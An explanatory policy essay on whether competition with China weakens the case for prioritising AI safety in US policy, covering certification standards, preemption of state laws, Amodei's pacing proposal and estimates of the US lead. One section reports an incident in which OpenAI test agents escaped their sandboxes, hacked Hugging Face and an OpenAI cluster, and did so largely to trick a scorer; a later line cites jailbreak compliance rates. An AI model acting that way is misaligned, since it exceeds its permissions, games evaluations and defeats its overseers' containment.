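# Does competition with China change the case for putting safety first in US AI policy?

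## What does prioritising safety-critical AI mean, and why is China an objection to it?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American debates about how strictly to control the technology often turn to China. Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, want the United States to develop its most capable systems more slowly, or to put more of its effort into systems that engineers can show to be reliable. Opponents usually reply that China would use the time to take the lead.

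Safety-critical AI is AI whose failure can kill people or cause grave damage, for example in aircraft, hospitals, power grids and weapons. The term depends on how a system is used, so a language model is safety-critical when it chooses drug doses but not when it recommends restaurants. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer whose early work led to an airborne collision-avoidance system, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* that what counts as safe depends on the application.

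### What high assurance demands

High assurance is a standard under which people may use a system only once evidence shows that it meets a stated level of reliability. The software that moves an airliner's control surfaces is held to this standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, ranks failures by their effects and sets a tolerable frequency for each rank. Under the FAA's guidance in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The manufacturer must show that no single fault can cause such a failure and that its probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. For a failure that might seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers, the limit is about one in ten million per flight hour.

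Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, retraces one derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet flies about ten million hours. The derivation assumes that each aircraft has ten systems and that each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways. If none of those hundred failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of roughly one in a billion per hour.

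A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can establish the number through flight testing. The FAA also accepts that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system. It therefore relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and catching errors in requirements, design and code. The main guideline for software is DO-178. In the edition that Rushby describes, software whose failure could be catastrophic had to meet 66 objectives, against 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers had to trace each requirement to code and tests, and people independent of the development team had to carry out some of the checks. Rapita Systems, which supplies software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at the top level of the current edition, 33 of them with independent checking.

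Rushby acknowledges a gap in this scheme. The objectives concern whether the software is correct, but the target is a failure rate, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should guarantee that the target is met. He infers from the safety record that the method works, and gives part of the credit to thorough accident investigation and to an industry that changes slowly. In 2011 he wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. That record ended with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor.

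Neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, fit the scheme poorly. A network learns its behaviour from data, so an engineer cannot point to the lines of code that carry out a given requirement. High assurance for AI therefore needs either new kinds of evidence or designs that limit what the network can do, for instance by letting a simpler, certified program overrule it.

### Slowing and redirecting

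"Putting safety first" can refer to two different policies, slowing AI development and redirecting it. Slowing means reducing the rate at which capability grows in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government could do this by limiting compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run AI models) or by restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Redirecting means moving money, talent and procurement towards high-assurance uses, without necessarily reducing total effort. For example, a defence department could buy only systems with demonstrated reliability, or a research agency could fund better methods of verification.

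Part of the case for redirecting effort towards safety-critical AI is that it would speed up adoption. Hunt (2020), then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that sound standards would bring AI into aviation, health care and the military sooner. Without them, he thought, the benefits would stay technically feasible but always a few years away.

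Competition with China bears directly on proposals to slow AI, because they aim to hold back the frontier. Whether it also counts against redirecting work towards safety-critical AI depends on what the two countries are competing for. Moving engineers from frontier training to verifying medical software is a loss if the goal is to be first to build a model with some very high level of general ability, but it may be a gain if the goal is an economy and an army that can rely on AI in daily use.

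### Two reasons to put safety first

One reason to prioritise safety-critical AI is that AI can fail in high-stakes uses, and this reason requires no assumptions about future systems. A model that gave a dangerous instruction once in 10,000 hours would seem excellent in an office. If the same model ran an airliner's flight controls and that instruction could bring the aircraft down, its failure rate would be 100,000 times the FAA's target of one in a billion flight hours. Copies of a model share its faults, so a thousand hospitals running the same system could make the same mistake in the same week. But the damage is usually limited to the place of use, and many of these industries already have regulators. The argument therefore supports redirecting AI development but gives little reason to slow work on frontier models.

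The other reason is that frontier models themselves could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or through loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot be reliably stopped or corrected. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) list help with cyber and biological attacks alongside loss of control, while also favouring vigorous competition with China. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), described such scenarios as "considerably less hypothetical" by the summer of 2026. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its most emblematic example is a break-in that July.

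OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several of the company's models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, had its own isolated virtual computer, which OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they used flaws in that store to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent collected exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next two days, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gather more credentials. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July,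 three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and from Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The effort was pointless because, according to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained it. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued with it.

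OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for this test, and the test called for hacking, so the episode is weak evidence of how often an ordinary product would behave this way. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked for an outside analysis of only 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt adds that the inquiry did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked.

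Even so, no human directed the attack, and the agents got past several barriers OpenAI had built to contain them. An internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company failed to act on. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July events fully meet the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions. They only partly meet the second half, because OpenAI stopped the agents once it noticed them.

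If the danger is that AI capabilities advance faster than safeguards, certifying hospital software will not remove it, and slowing AI development becomes a serious option. OpenAI itself concluded that it might have to pace capabilities when its safeguards fell behind.

### The objection in four premises

The China objection is that US safety measures would make the country lose its lead over China, and that losing the lead would be worse than the risks the measures reduce. The lead is the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. President Trump's version of the objection is that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to pace development, but he too treats the American lead as the limit on how far they can slow down.

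*Regulate or Compete?*, an earlier forum post on US policy, tried to break the objection into parts. It considered separately how likely the United States is to keep its lead, and concluded that the lead and the dangers were both large enough to justify guardrails, even if they slowed innovation somewhat. The objection can be divided further into four premises, and it needs all of them.

| Premise | Questions that test it |
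|---|---|
| 1. Safety measures cost speed. | How much of the lead would safety measures cost? Do strict reliability requirements help or hurt a competitor? |
| 2. Lost speed costs the lead. | How far ahead is the United States, and what keeps it ahead? How much of the lead would safety measures cost? |
| 3. China will not show matching restraint. | What does China want from AI, and how does it control the risks? Could the two countries restrain each other? |
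| 4. Losing the lead is worse than the risk avoided. | Does a race make it rational to cut safety? Is a lost lead worse than a less safe one? |

A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that a safety measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and that the catastrophe would do harm H. Suppose that the same measure raises the probability of losing the lead by Δq, and that losing it would do harm C. The objection defeats the measure only if

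Δq × C > Δp × H.

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about Δq. If any of them is false for a given measure, Δq is close to zero and the objection fails, even if C is very large. Premise 4 is the comparison itself. Estimates of all four quantities are rough, and those for H and C are little better than guesses, so the inequality is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

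The objection also has to be assessed measure by measure. A rule that AI in airliners must meet the FAA's standard doesn't apply to a company training a frontier model, so premise 1 fails. Stronger protection against the theft of trained models does slow researchers somewhat, but it also makes it harder for a follower to catch up by stealing them, so premise 2 may fail even though premise 1 holds. A six-month pause in frontier training slows development by design, and its defenders have to show that the lead would survive a six-month delay, that China would pause too, or that the danger is worse than the loss. An indefinite halt would eventually use up any lead, so only the failure of premise 3 or premise 4 could justify it.

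### The 2023 exchange over a moratorium

People were already disputing each of these premises in the spring of 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk were among the signatories. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it wanted a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and was not seeking a general ban on AI research or on systems already in use.

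Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied within weeks that a pause would "simply benefit China". Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, also quotes him as saying that the concerns might be understated and that he feared a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety because each fears losing to others who cut it. Schmidt and the signatories could agree on much of the risk and still disagree about the pause, because they differed over what China would do with six months.

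A Microsoft executive put premise 3 more bluntly when he told a Vox reporter that he did not believe for a moment that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had. He compared the contest to the Cold War with Russia. Robert Wright quoted him in Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* and gave two replies. First, the Chinese government had just published AI rules stricter than anything under discussion in the West, which was evidence against the view that China would never hold back. Wright conceded, though, that the rules might be meant to keep research under central control rather than to slow it. His second reply addressed premise 4. He argued that the US would also lose to China if hasty AI threw it into disorder while China stayed stable, and he thought this a more plausible defeat than conquest or economic strangulation.

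Helen Toner of CSET made two further arguments against the objection. In a Foreign Affairs essay, which CSET's *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess* summarises, she called the fear that regulation would hand China the lead overblown, because Chinese developers lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. If a follower depends on the leader's work, slowing the leader also slows the follower, which weakens premise 2. This argument rested on the state of Chinese AI in 2023 and needs checking against later measurements. Her second argument does not depend on conditions in 2023. In remarks to Vox, which CSET's *The Case for Slowing Down AI* reports, she objected to describing AI development as a race because it has no finish line. If she is right, a country that is some months behind may later catch up, and C in the inequality is smaller than talk of winning and losing implies.

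According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, industry and national-security figures have used the race with China to argue against antitrust enforcement and data-privacy rules as well as pauses in AI development. It says this argument began as an occasional talking point and has become an institutional position.

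## How has rivalry with China shaped US policy on AI safety so far?

The Trump administration set out its approach to AI in July 2025, in an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*, with China as the rival. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." On his figures, a rule that delayed American developers by one month could use up a ninth to a sixth of the lead.

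Most of the plan aimed to increase American speed and reach. It loosened rules that delayed large building projects such as data centres, and proposed selling complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. The law firm Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025) describes the wider goal as an American-led alliance that would "counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies". The plan did call for federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks, so it did not treat every safety measure as an obstacle to competing. It also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, despite concerns that they could help Beijing, as Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) noted.

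### Overriding state AI laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have legislated instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The administration and many Republicans in Congress want federal policy to preempt, or override, these laws.

In November 2025, Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes, warning that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language that week, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The dates below come from two articles in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends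 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones | The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law |
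| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | The commission asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar new state duties on frontier developers in three areas | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

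By the end of November 2026, none of these attempts had produced a statute. But Colorado weakened its law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

The argument that competition with China justifies overriding state AI laws is much stronger for some laws than for others. A state law on deepfakes or children's online safety has little effect on how fast a company can train a frontier model, so overriding it does almost nothing to protect the US lead. The argument is more relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. But the three areas the Act would bar states from regulating are risk disclosure, outside audits and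 incident reports. Requirements in these areas take staff time and might delay a release, but they don't limit training.

The industry also has reasons for preemption that have nothing to do with China, including a preference for one set of rules over fifty. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, complained of conflicting state requirements and the burden on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

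### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He accepts that it did little economic damage, but argues that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers on a huge scale.

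Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

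By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. Model training would continue. The plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares it to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for other companies.
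2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies.

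Amodei combines these steps with tighter controls on China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says he demands an end to sales of advanced chips and action against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists limits on chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft. He wants the democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

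If only American companies slow down, their lead shrinks. Anything that slows China, such as chip controls, therefore gives American developers more time for safety work before they fall behind. In the inequality, chip controls and better security reduce Δq, the added risk of losing the lead.

But the lead may be too short for his plan. 80,000 Hours puts it at about six and a half months, and Amodei hopes for a year or two. If only the democracies slow down, they are unlikely to get that much time unless the controls hold China back considerably. Otherwise China would have to slow down too, so the third step is much more important than its place at the end of the list suggests.

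Two American critics criticized the plan for opposite reasons. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, thinks it doesn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

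In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions whether the lead deserves so much weight. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. This challenges premise 4 by making C, the harm from losing the lead, smaller.

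### How Washington and the industry replied

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei, but Trump did not. On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that were raising "things that won't happen", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details. He also argued, without explaining how, that winning would itself help to deal with the risks. If that is right, a safety measure that loses the US its lead also makes the catastrophe more likely, and the comparison in premise 4 shifts in favour of speed.

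That month Trump also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that fears of AI taking over the world were a "hoax" and that people who attacked AI might be helping China. Huang's lobbying on China conflicts with Amodei's proposal. He had spent months seeking permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the administration granted it in December 2025, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

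Some congressional Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the House's September recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Congress passed no comprehensive AI law that autumn. Johnson later supported chip export limits aimed at China.

The White House instead reached a voluntary agreement with the companies. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its commitments. Each company will:

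- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

For now nobody can enforce the accord's commitments, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Its external assessments resemble Amodei's first step, but the signatories did not promise evaluators the continuing, employee-like access he had asked for. None of the four commitments limits the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the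 accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology.

Trump's position softened after his party lost the midterm elections on 3 November. When *60 Minutes* asked him, in an interview broadcast on 8 November, whether America should accept the risks of AI to beat China, he replied that the risks were manageable. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he did not "mind guardrails" and would work on them with Democrats, but opposed any regulation that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

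Taken literally, that objection is much weaker than "whoever wins AI wins". It rules out measures that would leave the United States far behind but allows ones that would delay it by a few weeks. Whether it rules out a particular measure therefore depends on how long a delay the measure would cause. Trump also claimed that "China has no guardrails", which is wrong, since the Chinese government had published AI rules by the spring of 2023.

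On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reported. But a day later he announced that he and Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that he gave no further details.

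### Safety measures that the rivalry encouraged

Competition with China has also given officials reasons to add controls, most clearly to protect American models. According to Mint's *How America's dizzying AI strategy plays into China's hands*, administration officials say that Chinese companies steal American companies' intellectual property and use it to build capabilities that endanger national security. Officials have even considered banning Chinese models. Keeping a dangerous model out of other hands both reduces misuse and protects the American lead, so the goals of safety and competition largely coincide here. But by mid-September the administration had held off on sanctioning Chinese companies found to have carried out systematic distillation. NDTV attributes much of the American caution to China's hold over rare earths, which the United States needs for missiles and drones.

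Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the US lead in AI gives it time to negotiate with China on safety. The usual objection is that competition leaves no time for such talks. In May 2026 he said that the United States was in a position to seek an AI agreement with China because American companies were winning, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Инструмент не для всех* ("A tool not for everyone"). He wanted a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

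Bessent sought both to restrict China's access to advanced American chips and to negotiate with China that November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), he pushed for months for a rule barring Chinese companies from using the chips remotely, and won it just before leaving for talks in China. The agenda included safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a channel for AI emergencies.

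Rivalry with China has had less influence on government testing of American models, though Trump has used it as an argument for limiting further controls. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary system for federal review of frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Trump said he was considering tighter controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, 2026).

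### Congress and the voters after the midterms

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The exit poll is poor evidence on the China objection because it grouped AI with data centres, which many communities oppose because of noise and pollution, and voters did not have to choose between safety and staying ahead of China.

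In a poll published in November 2025 by the public relations firm Edelman, 32% of American respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 87% in China, according to IBTimes UK. If distrust is slowing adoption in the United States, evidence that AI is reliable could help the country compete. But the poll doesn't show that better evidence would increase trust.

In early December, chip controls had the broadest support in the outgoing Congress. Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, both favoured adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate for inclusion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

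The future of rules for American developers was less certain. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was adding wider incident reporting, along with disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues note that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes and that she might go ahead without him. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026). Members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Democrats will need some Republican support to turn a safety bill into law while a Republican is president.

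On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published his own outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants the United States to hold firm on chip controls.

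### Strategic reasons and commercial interests

In December 2025, Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, having warned that such laws would help China catch up. The same month, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese buyers, so it did not act on its fear of China when doing so would have cost American companies money. American technology companies stood to gain from both decisions. Motives are hard to prove, but Semafor had already quoted Republican senator John Kennedy, who suspected that "some CEOs talked the president into" an earlier approval of chip sales.

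Trump defends the sales by arguing that China will make its own chips if American companies don't supply them. Republican senator Todd Young has warned that refusing to sell less advanced chips could cede ground to Chinese manufacturers. Someone could sincerely believe this and also think that state laws endanger the US lead. Even so, the sales weaken the claim that every month counts, because computing power is one of the things Chinese developers most lack.

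The rule on remote access to chips, issued on 16 November 2026, is better evidence that concern about China can change policy at a commercial cost, because it closed off business for companies that rent out American chips overseas. It came after months of delay, when reports of a suspected Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's chief executive had made inaction politically damaging.

Anthropic has commercial interests here too. Chinese companies offer models at a fraction of the American price and could take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's revenue as well as the American lead. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Commercial interest explains his support for embedded evaluators less well, because Anthropic accepted them before any law required it to. But Amodei says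 that responsible practices help the company recruit.

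## How far ahead is the United States, and what keeps it ahead?

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to about nine months, partly because they measure different things.

### Measuring the lead

The blogger scaling01 describes two ways to measure a gap in time in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current performance. A forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current performance. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on future chips and talent and on how much AI speeds up research. Analysts can also compare the two sides' scores on a single date.

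Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the backward-looking gap. It scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, partly because companies release models at irregular intervals.

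For example, DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. The best American model that December, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 9.4 points higher, at 154.0. The gap in months is uncertain because Epoch gives V3.2 an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 147.2. An American model had reached the bottom of that range by January 2025, but none reached the top until July, so the gap could have been under five months or as much as ten.

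Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, seemed to show a much smaller lead. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464 (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026).

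The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. The 39-point difference is meaningful because, under the usual chess formula, it implies that the American model would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

That result is compatible with a lead of seven months. Many questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for a model from the previous year, so progress on hard tasks changes few votes. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found gaps from 1.4% to 6.8% in the same month, depending on the metric. Months are more useful than percentages for judging the China objection, because safety measures take time.

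### Newer estimates and government tests

Chinese models seemed to gain ground in the first half of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that compared leading open-weight models with closed frontier ones. AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch.

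Heffernan reports, however, that a joint US-UK government assessment found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber capabilities. A high Arena rating is therefore a poor guide to the abilities that worry security officials most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a test of safeguards by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

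By late autumn, the American lead appeared to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores from Artificial Analysis, which ranks models across many tests, of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores somewhat, so the 18-point gap can't be compared with earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* still gave three to six months as researchers' usual estimate of the lead.

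| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| AISI, mid-2026, in NDTV | Open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours, autumn 2026 | Best models across dozens of tests | 6.5 |
| Epoch, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Projection if curbs on distillation hold | Up to 9 |

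Public releases probably understate the lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models for internal use for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The two months are the analyst's own judgement, since outsiders can't observe unreleased models. AISI's comparison may be inaccurate because it covers only open-weight models, and Anthropic notes that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary.

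### Where the lead comes from

The US lead comes mainly from having more compute, much of which comes from having more money to spend on it. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that export controls and limited capital both constrain Chinese companies.

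The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much of the lead comes from compute. ChinaTalk and Heffernan describe its method:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how scores on Epoch's index have risen with compute, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
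3. Experiments such as DeepSeek's with its R1 model suggest that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.
4. The remaining lead is about 6.5 months, close to what the tests show.

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth about 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead without distillation is

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R.

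Recovering half the lead then has the same effect as quadrupling China's compute, which is also how 80,000 Hours describes the benefit of distillation.

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 which estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14%. At that ratio, only about five to one, the formula gives a lead of less than eight months, which would leave little for distillation to explain. But the Federal Reserve compared whole countries, while IFP compared the companies that build frontier models, which is more relevant here.

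Converting compute to months is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold per year as methods improve, depending on how the data are averaged. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present models in a year at the 16-fold rate and in about eight months at the 60-fold rate. These rates include whatever followers gained by distillation, so they can't be used to estimate the lead without distillation.

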